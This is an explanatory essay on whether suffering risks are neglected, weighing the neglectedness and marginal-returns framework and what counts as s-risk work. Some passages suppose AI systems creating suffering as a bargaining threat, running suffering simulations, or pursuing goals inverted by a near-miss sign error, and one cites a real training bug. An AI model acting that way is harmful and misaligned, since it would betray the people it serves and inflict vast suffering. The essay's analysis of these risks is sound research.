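# Are s-risks neglected? How to judge the claim and what the evidence shows

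## What s-risks are and what it means to call them neglected

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of an event that would cause cosmically significant amounts of suffering. The concept comes from debates about what might go wrong in the far future if humans or their machines settle space and fill it with minds that can feel. Researchers have studied advanced AI more than any other source of s-risks. People who work on s-risks often say that hardly anyone else does, and that an additional dollar or researcher would therefore do an unusual amount of good, but the second claim does not follow from the first alone.

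David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the argument its standard form in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses mainly on s-risks and was then called the Foundational Research Institute. They argued against the habit of treating the future as a choice between extinction and utopia.

### How s-risks differ from extinction risks

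The established term in 2016 was existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced for any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this groups an empty universe with a universe full of misery, though many moral views consider one much worse than the other. An s-risk can also occur without an existential catastrophe. In their example, a future holds 10^35 happy beings and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. With one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, humanity's potential is largely intact, but the amount of suffering is still enormous.

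Max Daniel, who worked at the same institute, drew the contrast differently in a conference talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017). He sorts risks by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Extinction affects every future generation and removes everything they would have valued. An s-risk could reach still further, across much of the universe, and leave its victims worse off than if they had never existed. Daniel therefore presents s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. According to a note added in 2019, however, this depends on what "potential" means. Someone who thinks humanity could fulfil its potential in a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness would consider that outcome an s-risk but not an existential risk.

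The distinction matters in practice because some measures that protect against extinction do little to reduce suffering. Disaster shelters and defences against pandemics make human survival more likely, but Daniel argues that, to a first approximation, they do not change where the survivors' civilisation is heading. Althaus and Gloor suspect that shelters could even make matters worse if the people who rebuild have worse values or compete harder to develop new weapons.

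The definition has changed since 2017. Daniel's talk defined an s-risk as severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Read literally, wording like this might cover a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally get headaches, because there are so many inhabitants. Readers told the Center they found this off-putting, since it seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent the whole utopia. The Center now requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the probability-weighted average of suffering across all possible futures. The average includes only suffering that life from Earth might have some control over.

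Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected future suffering comes to 1,000 units and all suffering in Earth's history comes to one. An event that would add two units met the old definition, at least loosely, but doesn't meet the new one, while an event that would add 500 meets both. The change makes the boundary blurry, because nobody knows the expected total and an event can stop counting as an s-risk just because someone raises their estimate of an unrelated disaster. The new wording also makes s-risks large almost by definition, at least for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. It doesn't settle how likely any particular s-risk is or whether anyone can prevent it.

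### Three ways an s-risk could come about

The usual classification is by cause, and it comes from Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*.

Incidental s-risks arise when someone pursues another goal and suffering is a by-product. An advanced AI system might run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people to predict what they will do, and the simulated people might be able to suffer. Nobody would want them to suffer, but preventing it would require giving something up. Factory farming also causes suffering as a by-product, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

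Agential s-risks involve an agent that intends the harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or strategy. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the example of AI systems with different goals that fail to reach a compromise, after which one of them creates suffering as a tactic, though none of them values suffering for its own sake. The guide also describes "near misses", in which training almost succeeds in giving an AI human values, but a small error makes the AI seek to create suffering rather than prevent it. A similar but harmless error occurred at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximise them instead.

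Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and similar suffering may occur, now or in the future, across many planets. AI is relevant here mostly because it might not be used to help. A spacefaring civilisation with AI good enough to plan a safe intervention might still leave the animals alone, out of indifference or because it prefers nature undisturbed. Baumann worries less about this kind of s-risk than the others because nothing observed so far suggests that such suffering is common in the universe. If people carried wildlife to other planets themselves, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

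Many of these scenarios assume digital minds, meaning AI systems or other computer-based minds that might have experiences. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer, though Daniel points out that most current theories allow it in principle.

### Why moral views matter here

Almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal. Suffering-focused ethical views go further and give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. The milder versions in DiGiovanni's survey accept an increase in suffering only if it brings a much greater amount of good. Stricter ones, such as negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of good can outweigh an increase in suffering, or at least in the worst forms of suffering.

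A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, can think s-risks are terrible and still spend on preventing extinction first if s-risks are improbable enough. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reasons somewhat like this. In its 2022 profile *'S-risks'*, Benjamin Hilton guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself, and gives this as part of the reason for focusing on extinction. In 2026, 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", which are separate from its core problems.

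### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems to find where extra work or money would do the most good. In his talk, Daniel warns against skipping it. He rejects the argument that, because s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is the best thing to do. However bad an outcome would be, money spent on preventing it is wasted if its probability is zero or nobody can affect it.

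80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* sets out the three questions that people in this field usually ask instead. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, which for a risk includes how likely the bad event is. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how few people work on the problem now and how little money it receives. It matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later effort achieves less.

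In that scheme "neglected" has a plain meaning. In ordinary argument it slides between three.

Sometimes "neglected" means that few people and little money go to the problem. This is the easiest meaning to check, and 80,000 Hours calls an estimate of these resources the most objective measure of neglect. But an unimportant problem can also be neglected in this sense. 80,000 Hours gives the joking example of a campaign to bring back Crystal Pepsi, a discontinued soft drink.

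Sometimes "neglected" means that there is a shortfall, so the problem gets less than it deserves. Daniel uses the word this way when he says that s-risk "gets less attention than is warranted". Judging that claim requires a view of how much the problem deserves, which depends on how probable s-risks are and how suffering weighs against happiness. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in the field's budget and still disagree about whether there is a shortfall. There can also be a shortfall without scarcity, since a problem that already receives billions may deserve more.

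"Neglected" sometimes also means that work on a problem has high marginal value, so the next dollar would do a lot of good. Only this meaning can guide a donor's decision. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the three questions to estimate the good done per extra unit of resources, which is its ultimate aim.

Two of 80,000 Hours' examples show that an extra dollar doesn't always achieve more where resources are scarcer. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes. This is scarcity, and arguably a shortfall too, but many scientists think the problem is very hard, so an extra dollar might achieve little. Global health receives about $300 billion a year, yet a donor can still save a life for around $3,000 by paying for antimalarial medicines.

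### The argument of 2016 and 2017

Althaus and Gloor say that in 2016 their institute was the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. They add in a footnote that two others, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put "significant effort" into the subject, but that s-risks received only a very small portion of all the effort going into the long-term future. They attribute this to psychology, unfamiliarity with the ways vast suffering could arise, and overconfidence in forecasts of a happy future. They argue that because so few people have worked on s-risks, "we should expect there to be several low-hanging fruits", and that research into ways of averting s-risks may have particularly high expected value on the margin.

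This conclusion concerns research into strategies and is qualified with "may", though people sometimes state it more broadly. Althaus and Gloor give a separate reason to think the problem is tractable, which is that avoiding whole classes of terrible outcomes could be easier than hitting the small target of a utopia. They do not name a project that was waiting for money.

Daniel's version concedes more. The written text says that work on s-risk is "clearly not totally neglected", because some work on AI safety and AI policy, including some at the two institutes just mentioned, already reduces it. Daniel thinks work aimed at s-risks in particular is missing. In his toy example, an AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would prevent suffering that lasts longer than that. In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent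 them*, the transcript of the talk, he says that much existing work reduces s-risks "by accident" and that few people look for the interventions that would reduce them most. So there may be good opportunities that nobody has taken. He also admits that reducing s-risks is hard and not yet well understood.

Both texts came from the organisation that stood to gain if readers agreed, and both end their discussion of neglect by saying that the organisation fills an important niche with plenty of room for others. That interest is a reason to want numbers, though not to dismiss the texts, and neither text gives any for people or money. The 80,000 Hours profile later put the field at fewer than 50 people.

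To get from "few people work on it" to "extra money does much good", a donor has to accept several further claims:

1. Resources really are scarce, even after counting work that reduces s-risks under another name. DiGiovanni mentions people who try to reduce political polarisation for the sake of better government and may lower s-risks along the way. If such people have already taken the best opportunities, the problem is less neglected than it looks.
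2. The first efforts in a field achieve more than later ones. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of 80,000 Hours' method, objects that some problems yield little until all the pieces come together at the end.
3. Other people stay away for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours accepts neglect as a sign of opportunity only on this condition. Squeamishness would qualify, and so would a lack of concern for the victims. If capable people have looked and found nothing useful to do, the small size of the field is a warning.
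4. Someone can use the money now, which takes researchers to hire and projects to start, and the donation pays for work that would not have gone ahead anyway.
5. The work makes s-risks less likely, and does not make them worse by another route. DiGiovanni worries, for instance, that progress in giving AI systems human values could raise the chance of a near miss.
6. The same dollar would do less good elsewhere, above all in general AI safety, which lowers some s-risks already.

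## How the amount already spent bears on the value of spending more

A donor can put several of those claims into one formula. Holden Karnofsky worked out an informal version around 2013, when he was choosing causes for GiveWell Labs, the project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry whose initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, credits the exact version to Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, modelled research on problems when nobody knows how hard they are, and the result gave "tractability" a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours built its scoring system on the same idea:

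> good per extra dollar = (good ÷ points solved) × (points solved ÷ % growth in the budget) × (% growth in the budget ÷ extra dollars)

A point here is one per cent of the whole problem, and the brackets are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "Points solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "% growth in the budget" cancels between tractability and neglectedness, which leaves good per extra dollar.

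If a field already has R dollars, one more dollar increases its resources by a fraction 1/R. Neglectedness in this formula is therefore 1/R, which can be calculated without judgement.

In an invented example, solving a whole problem is worth 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point solved is worth 10, and a 1% increase in funding solves a tenth of a percentage point. If the field already has $1 million, a donor who adds $10,000 increases funding by 1%, which does one unit of good. If the field already has $100 million, the same $10,000 increases funding by 0.01% and does a hundredth of a unit.

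The example assumed that tractability is the same for both sizes of field, so that 1% more money solves a tenth of a point whether that 1% is $10,000 or $1 million. Nothing in the algebra guarantees this. *Against neglectedness* objects that the formula's added terms cancel, so one could just as well multiply and divide by any irrelevant quantity. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft defence from 2025, replies that the formula is the chain rule from calculus, so it holds whatever the relation between money and progress. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* likewise calls the bare version "assumption-free". This answers the charge of error, but it also means that the formula alone gives no reason to prefer small fields without a view about how progress changes as money accumulates.

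### Return curves

Suppose tractability, k, stays the same as a field grows. Each extra dollar then adds k/R of progress. Adding up these gains shows that total progress grows as k·ln(R), so every doubling of funding adds the same amount, k × ln 2. In the example k is 10 percentage points, so a doubling solves 10 × 0.69, or about 7 percentage points of the problem.

Under this curve, a field 100 times smaller gains 100 times as much from the next dollar, if the two problems match in scale and in k. If progress instead grows as R^a, the next dollar adds a·R^(a−1), and the smaller field's advantage is a factor of 100^(1−a).

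| Total progress grows as | The next dollar adds | Advantage of a field with a hundredth of the money |
|---|---|---|
| k·ln(R) | k/R | 100 times |
| R^0.25 | 0.25 ÷ R^0.75 | about 32 times |
| R^0.5, the square root | 0.5 ÷ R^0.5 | 10 times |
| R, a straight line | the same at any size | none |
| R^1.5 | more as the field grows | a tenth, so the larger field gains more |

The difference between a factor of 100 and a factor of 10 is enough to change a decision. 80,000 Hours scores each factor it considers on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their totals differ by four points or more, and treat a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. A hundredfold difference in funding is worth four points if returns are logarithmic, but should be worth two if they follow a square root.

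There is decent evidence that returns usually diminish. 80,000 Hours reports that in the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes open to a donor now cost about ten times as much per life saved.

The case for a logarithmic curve in particular comes mostly from a model by Cotton-Barratt, in which a field consists of many separate problems. Their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $10,000 each, ten that cost $100,000 and ten that cost $1 million. If it solves the easiest first, it spends $100,000 on the first batch, $1 million on the second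 and $10 million on the third, and gets about the same benefit from each. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys roughly the same additional progress, which makes the curve logarithmic.

Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which they work on every problem at once with equal effort. He used 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the marginal return after 1,000 units of work would be a fifth of what it was after 200. In this model it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the 2 expected from a logarithm. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The logarithmic rule therefore holds fairly well even when researchers can't tell which problems are easy, though returns fall more slowly than it predicts when a field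 has few problems left. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this discrepancy matters much in practice, because work in real fields tends to open up new questions.

Real fields also provide some evidence. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar one, although Cotton-Barratt concedes that running out of easy targets may not explain all of it.

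If a field's progress has been measured, k can be estimated from the record. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research budgets grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months. Nobody has a comparable yearly figure for how much future suffering work on s-risks has averted.

All of this fits established fields better than new ones. Cotton-Barratt says that the theory breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than a logarithm gives, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones. Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors, and Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that this is a good proxy for progress. Still, it is almost the only evidence here on fields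 as young as s-risk research, and it suggests that the advantage of being early is 10 times where the usual formula gives 100. This is because, with square-root returns, each doubling of spending achieves more than the one before, so the value of additional money falls more slowly as a field grows.

### What happens near zero

As R approaches zero, k/R grows without limit. Taken literally, the formula implies that the first cent spent on any new problem would do more good than a cent spent on any problem that already has funding.

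In the example, k is 10 percentage points, so each doubling of spending solves about 7 percentage points of the problem. Going from $1 to $1 million takes about 20 doublings. A field that followed this curve from its first dollar would have solved 138% of the problem by the time it had spent $1 million, which is impossible, so the curve must be flatter at the start.

One simple fix is to replace k·ln(R) with k·ln(1 + R/R₀), where R₀ is roughly the budget at which diminishing returns set in. The next dollar then adds k/(R₀ + R), which can't exceed k/R₀. If R₀ is $1 million, a dollar adds about 50 times as much in a field with $1 million as in one with $100 million. But it adds only about twice as much in a field with $10,000 as in one with $1 million, whereas the original formula gives 100 times as much. Being even smaller therefore matters little once a field's budget is well below R₀, but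 nobody knows what R₀ is for s-risks.

80,000 Hours sets a floor for a different reason. Unless its staff have searched thoroughly, they assume that at least $1 million goes to any problem, because even obscure problems tend to have some group working on them that the staff may not have heard of. In practice, the floor also keeps them from applying the formula at spending levels so low that it fails.

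*Against neglectedness* argues that if nobody has worked on a problem, any effort is an infinite percentage increase, so progress per percentage increase is zero or undefined, and the problem looks unsolvable. This is a fault in the units, since the good that the first dollar does may be finite, and a donor can estimate it directly. Economists have the same trouble with price elasticities at a price of zero, and still use them at every other price.

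### Leverage as a replacement for neglectedness

The formula is also awkward for fields where returns don't diminish. *Against neglectedness* describes someone who donates $100 to a malaria charity after others have given $100,000, an increase of 0.1%. Someone who gives $200 after others have given $1 million adds 0.02%. The larger gift gets the lower neglectedness figure, even if every dollar buys the same number of nets.

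The product still comes out right, because with constant returns tractability rises exactly as fast as neglectedness falls. But it is strange to call a problem ten times more tractable merely because it has ten times the money. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, in *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, accept Cotton-Barratt's definitions as sensible and useful in many contexts, but think they make most intuitive sense when returns are logarithmic. They propose another split. Let W₀ be the total work it would take to solve the problem and X₀ the full solution, which is 100 if progress is in percentage points. Then

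> progress from the next unit of work = (X₀ ÷ W₀) × leverage

X₀ ÷ W₀ is the average progress per unit of work over the whole job, which measures how easy the problem is overall. Leverage is the progress from the next unit of work divided by that average.

Suppose a problem would take 1,000 researcher-years to solve, an average of 0.1 percentage points of progress per researcher-year. With constant returns, every researcher achieves the average, so leverage is 1 however many people have joined. With square-root returns, leverage is 5 when the field has used 1% of the researcher-years, 1 when it has used a quarter and 0.5 at the end. If the first 50 researcher-years go entirely on groundwork, leverage starts at zero and rises later. Leverage can therefore be lower in a tiny field than in a crowded one, whereas 1/R always falls as R grows.

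Leverage is harder to measure than R. Anyone with access to budgets can estimate R, but calculating leverage requires knowing how much the next unit of work would achieve, which is what a donor wants to find out. No one can say how many researcher-years it would take to "solve" s-risks either. Leverage is still a better way to think about the problem than 1/R because it leads people to ask whether easy opportunities remain, though they can't use it to find the answer.

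### Work that pays off only when complete

*Against neglectedness* argues that the idea of doing the easiest work first doesn't apply to some problems. A vaccine that almost works protects nobody. If developing it takes a fixed number of hours, all of them are needed, and the first is worth no more than the last. The essay lists "friendly AI research" among its examples. Some work on s-risks could be similar. For instance, a method for keeping AI systems from carrying out cruel threats might be worth little until it was reliable.

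In reply, Cotton-Barratt considers the same kind of problem, where spending a threshold amount D solves it completely and spending any less achieves nothing. The donor doesn't know D. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps between $1 million and $10 billion. Raising the budget from $1 million to $10 million costs $9 million and has a 25% chance of solving the problem. Raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion has the same 25% chance, judged before any money is spent, but costs $9 billion. Expected progress therefore grows with the logarithm of spending, even though actual progress is all or nothing.

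The figure of 1,000 for how many times more an early dollar is worth than a late one needs correcting. A donor who arrives after the first billion dollars have been spent without success knows that D must lie in the last step. The chance of success there is now 100%, so the early dollar is worth 250 times the late one. This is still a big advantage for the field that has barely begun.

The reply depends on real uncertainty about D. When the COVID pandemic began, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing, because everyone knew that making and delivering doses for billions of people would take far more. For s-risk research, the uncertainty seems wide enough for Cotton-Barratt's argument to work, at least for theoretical questions that one person might settle. The argument works less well for any s-risk that governments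 would have to prevent through a treaty.

### Set-up costs in a new field

In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes coming to this problem while researching the suffering of baitfish, of farmed fish released into rivers for anglers, and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Hardly anyone worked on these issues, which he had counted in their favour. Then he noticed how hard it would be to start. A new group has no earlier research to build on, its staff are all beginners with no one to learn from, and its fundraisers have to explain a problem their audience has never heard of. By contrast, a donor who finds that suicide hotlines are cost-effective can fund an existing one.

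Commenters on the essay suggested two ways of fitting set-up costs into the formula. One is to count them under tractability, because a small percentage increase in resources then solves a small percentage of the problem. This is correct, but it loses most of the convenience of simply counting resources. The other is to consider the size of the investment. If the groundwork costs $2 million, a donor with $50,000 may see no result, while a funder with $5 million can complete it and fund the good opportunities that follow. The small donor may still do well if others are likely to pay the rest.

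Early work also produces information, since later donors can learn even from a failed first attempt at a problem. For this reason, 80,000 Hours isn't sure that returns increase even at very small scales. Šimčikas himself calls set-up costs a minor argument and says the value of information can outweigh it.

Donny Feng argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a plateau. He expects diminishing returns where benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bednets. Returns may not diminish where a project has large fixed costs, where people get better with practice, or where each new participant makes the others more effective. His main example is solar power, which drew most of a record $386 billion of renewable energy investment in the first half of 2025. It still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and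 more investment continues to make panels cheaper and encourage people to build storage and grids. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a similar case for politics, where each additional protester can make a demonstration more powerful.

80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. But its guide makes an exception for issues with fewer than 100 people working on them, and its own profile put the number for s-risks below 50. By its own account, then, the usual assumption of diminishing returns might fail here. However, the field already has some foundations. The Center on Long-Term Risk was publishing on s-risks in 2016, and a new researcher can now read a typology, join a group and find a supervisor. Some of the set-up costs have therefore been paid, and a donor who funds an existing group doesn't pay them again.

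### Other donors may have good reasons

Even if returns diminish in every field, a dollar need not do more good in a smaller field. Suppose that progress in two fields, measured in units of good, is 100·ln(R) and ln(R), where R is the money spent in each field, and that all other donors know this and share the same values. They will fund the first field until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar in the second, which happens when the first has 100 times as much money. The second field is then 100 times more neglected, but a dollar does the same amount of good in either. If these donors leave a field empty, even the first dollar there would do less good than a dollar in the fields they fund.

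Real donors are far less well informed than this, and they disagree about values. The usual reply is therefore to compare only problems that look similar in scale and tractability, so that the difference in funding indicates where more money would do more good. This helps less than it seems to, because when two problems look equally good and one gets far more money, its funders may have noticed something an outsider has missed.

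A better reply is to look for a specific reason, unrelated to the problem's relevance or tractability, why others undervalue it, as *Neglectedness is not enough* requires. 80,000 Hours goes further and says that someone who cares about something X times more than the average person should expect X times the impact from working on it, judged by their own values.

Suppose a new donor values progress in the smaller of the two fields above ten times as highly as everyone else does. For that donor, a dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar in the larger field, not 100 times as much, even though the field is 100 times smaller. The advantage is only as large as the disagreement over values, because the rest of the difference in size comes from other people sensibly giving less to a less promising field. Donors who give unusual weight to suffering therefore have a reason, which donors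 with average values lack, to expect high marginal value from spending on s-risks, even if both look at the same budget.

### Neglectedness as weak evidence

Some critics would drop the neglectedness factor and keep the other two. They argue that the amount of resources is only an indirect sign of tractability, since it suggests that someone may already have tried the best ideas, and that it is often easier to look at the ideas themselves. Much of the money in a crowded field may also be going to poor projects. *Against neglectedness* went through a list of 76 British animal charities and found only four that appeared to focus on factory farming, which the essay regards as by far the most important near-term part of the area. A donor who dismissed animal welfare as crowded would have missed how few charities worked on this problem. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected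 problems* proposes counting the resources behind each solution instead of each problem.

Neglectedness is useful because direct estimates of cost-effectiveness are often unavailable. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing measured cost-effectiveness is sensible when the data exist. It turned to the three factors because such data mostly don't exist for political advocacy, original research and fields with no known interventions. Work on s-risks falls largely into the last two categories. Counting the resources already spent also helps show whether somebody else would have done the work anyway, which direct inspection of a project can miss. A critic could reasonably object that the count shows little more than this, because once a donor is considering a particular project, its staff and plans are better evidence than the size of the field.

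These estimates get worse when people can't estimate tractability and use a default instead. *ITN 201*, a 2025 essay on mistakes in such back-of-the-envelope estimates, describes the usual shortcut. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable than normal needs ten doublings of its funding, or about 1,000 times the money, to make the progress that one doubling brings on a normal problem. Few problems seem that hard, so people assume that tractability varies by a factor of 100 at most and base their judgment on scale and neglectedness.

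The essay then shows how someone could abuse the shortcut. Suppose a project will vaccinate 100 people, and its backers redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom no one can reach. The scale of the problem rises about 1,000 times. Neglectedness stays about the same because hardly anyone works on reaching the new group, and under the shortcut, tractability can fall by no more than 100 times. The project therefore scores at least ten times higher, although the money still vaccinates the same 100 people.

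This mistake is easier to make with s-risks than with almost any other problem, because s-risks are enormous by definition. Combining astronomical suffering with a tiny budget and a default value for tractability produces a huge score, even if no one has identified anything to do. *ITN 201* gives the example of animal suffering after advanced AI arrives, and notes that people today may be able to affect only a small part of it. It recommends narrowing the problem to the part that present-day work could influence and reducing the estimate of scale to match.

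### When a resource count is informative

A count of people or money says something useful about the next dollar to the extent that these conditions hold:

1. The count and the estimate of scale cover the same problem. Someone who measures scale by all future suffering can't then count only the researchers who use the word "s-risk". 80,000 Hours does leave out work that helps by accident, but lowers its tractability score to make up for it.
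2. The count covers the right period. Bednets wear out in about two years, so current spending is what matters for them. A research result lasts, so for research the relevant figure is everything spent so far. A field that has spent $5 million a year for 20 years has used $100 million, even if its yearly budget matches a newcomer's.
3. The field is past its set-up stage, or the new money is enough to get it there.
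4. The field contains many problems of varying difficulty, or one problem whose difficulty is truly unknown. If everyone can see that success will cost billions, a small budget is no sign of opportunity.
5. There is a reason for the neglect other than poor prospects, and the donor can name it.
6. The conclusion survives a less favourable curve. If a problem looks best only when a hundredfold difference in funding counts as a hundredfold advantage, the donor should try ten.
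7. Nothing better is available. If a donor can judge what a particular project would achieve, and whether it would go ahead without the donation, that estimate should override the count.

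## Deciding what counts as work on s-risks

The s-risk field can appear many times larger or smaller depending on who is counted as part of it. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, describes this difficulty for causes in general. A count of people or dollars matters only as a proxy for whether promising work remains, and Oesterheld expects that most people use the proxy because it is easier to measure. To infer from it whether promising work remains, they have to decide what the cause includes and allow for resources that will arrive later.

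80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to look better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health, and anyone with a motive can make a cause look better or worse by changing its scope. S-risk work can be defined very narrowly or very broadly. "Stopping AI systems from carrying out threats against each other" might occupy a dozen people, while "making the far future go well" would include most AI safety researchers and many political scientists.

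Anyone counting work on s-risks also has to decide how to treat people who help by accident. 80,000 Hours thinks, for instance, that most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers working on other things.

### The narrow count and the broad count

The narrow count covers people and groups whose stated aim is to reduce s-risks. It includes the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies suffering-focused ethics and ways to prevent s-risks. Someone who spends half the week on the subject counts as half a full-time worker. 80,000 Hours used a narrow count when it estimated that fewer than 50 people were "working explicitly on reducing s-risks". Two people counting this way independently would probably get similar totals.

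The broad count adds a weighted share of work that is done for other reasons but also reduces s-risks. The weights have to be estimated, and two people could easily disagree by a factor of three. But the broad count is closer to what a donor wants to know, because once someone has taken an opportunity, it is no longer available, whatever their reason for taking it.

Narrow and broad counts can differ widely even for a single funder. The EA Forum entry *Macroscopic Ventures* describes a nonprofit that gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. The nonprofit funds work on conflict, on malevolent or fanatical people who might misuse AI, and on AI welfare. All of this work is relevant to s-risks, and past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the entry never uses the term. A narrow count would include any grant to the Center and could leave out nearly everything else.

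### Candidates for the broad count

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems with different goals can reach agreements and avoid conflict. It could reduce the agential s-risks that come from failed bargaining. DiGiovanni mentions research on bargaining procedures that AI systems would have reason to adopt even when they disagree about what is fair. Another proposal is to train an AI to care about some harmless extra thing, called a "surrogate goal", so that anyone who threatens the AI will target that thing instead of people.

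The wider field of multi-agent safety has a looser connection to s-risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for proposals issued with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists conflict among its risks, alongside collusion, instability and security holes, but doesn't mention suffering. A project on how disputes between AI agents escalate might deserve a large weight, and a project on security holes almost none.

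Researchers on digital minds and AI welfare study whether AI systems could have experiences and, if so, how people should treat them. Their work could reduce incidental s-risks. If developers could tell that a system was suffering, and laws or norms obliged them to act, they would be less likely to run huge numbers of miserable minds for labour or simulations. But DiGiovanni describes how greater moral concern could backfire. People who value the lives of digital minds may want to create far more of them, and some of those lives would be bad.

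Work on malevolent or fanatical actors aims to keep powerful technology away from people who want to cause harm, or who would accept any amount of harm for a cause. Psychologists find that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together. DiGiovanni infers that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and keen on power. Practical measures include better security at AI companies and stronger checks on their leaders. Companies have their own reasons to keep out thieves, though, so anyone counting work on s-risks should give less weight to security work that companies would have paid for anyway.

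General alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, is the hardest to judge. Success would make it less likely that an uncontrolled AI runs simulations full of suffering or starts conflicts with other AI systems. But DiGiovanni doubts that alignment research robustly reduces s-risks. An AI that shares human values may share most people's indifference to digital minds, and a dictator can do more harm with an obedient AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* also stresses the danger of indifference and warns that aligning AI with present values could lock in today's moral failings.

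Alignment research also doesn't include everything that would help reduce s-risks. Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2016 argument for the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this point in *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks*. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to influence what kind of misaligned AI results, for example by making vengeful motives less likely, but an alignment researcher has little reason to work on that.

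### Near misses

Alignment research could also make s-risks more likely by replacing complete failures with near misses, where an AI's goals are almost right. Brian Tomasik gives two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses a plus and a minus, and the AI minimises everything people care about. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with something like severe depression.

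Tomasik finds the same pattern in a typing error from 2016. A Hillary Clinton campaign staffer was asked whether a suspicious email was real. The staffer meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account. A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

He compares the risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100%. With no alignment research, an AI would pursue something unrelated to human values, such as making paperclips, and the risk of a near miss would be about zero. The risk would also be zero with perfect alignment, and it peaks somewhere in between. Whether more alignment research raises or lowers this risk depends on which side of the peak the field is on, which nobody has established.

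A small chance of a near miss could matter a great deal. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that succeeded in minimising suffering could remove only that millionth, whereas a sign flip that made it maximise suffering would produce the maximum. Giving an AI this goal would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of a sign flip was above about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and takes no overall view. He also isn't sure that near misses are worse than complete failures, since the goal of an AI built only to make paperclips wouldn't stop it from simulating creatures in agony.

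A commenter on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* asked for a more realistic example than these two, which seems fair. Sign errors do happen, as when an OpenAI bug made a language model maximise badly rated outputs, but that case doesn't show that one could go unnoticed in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk.

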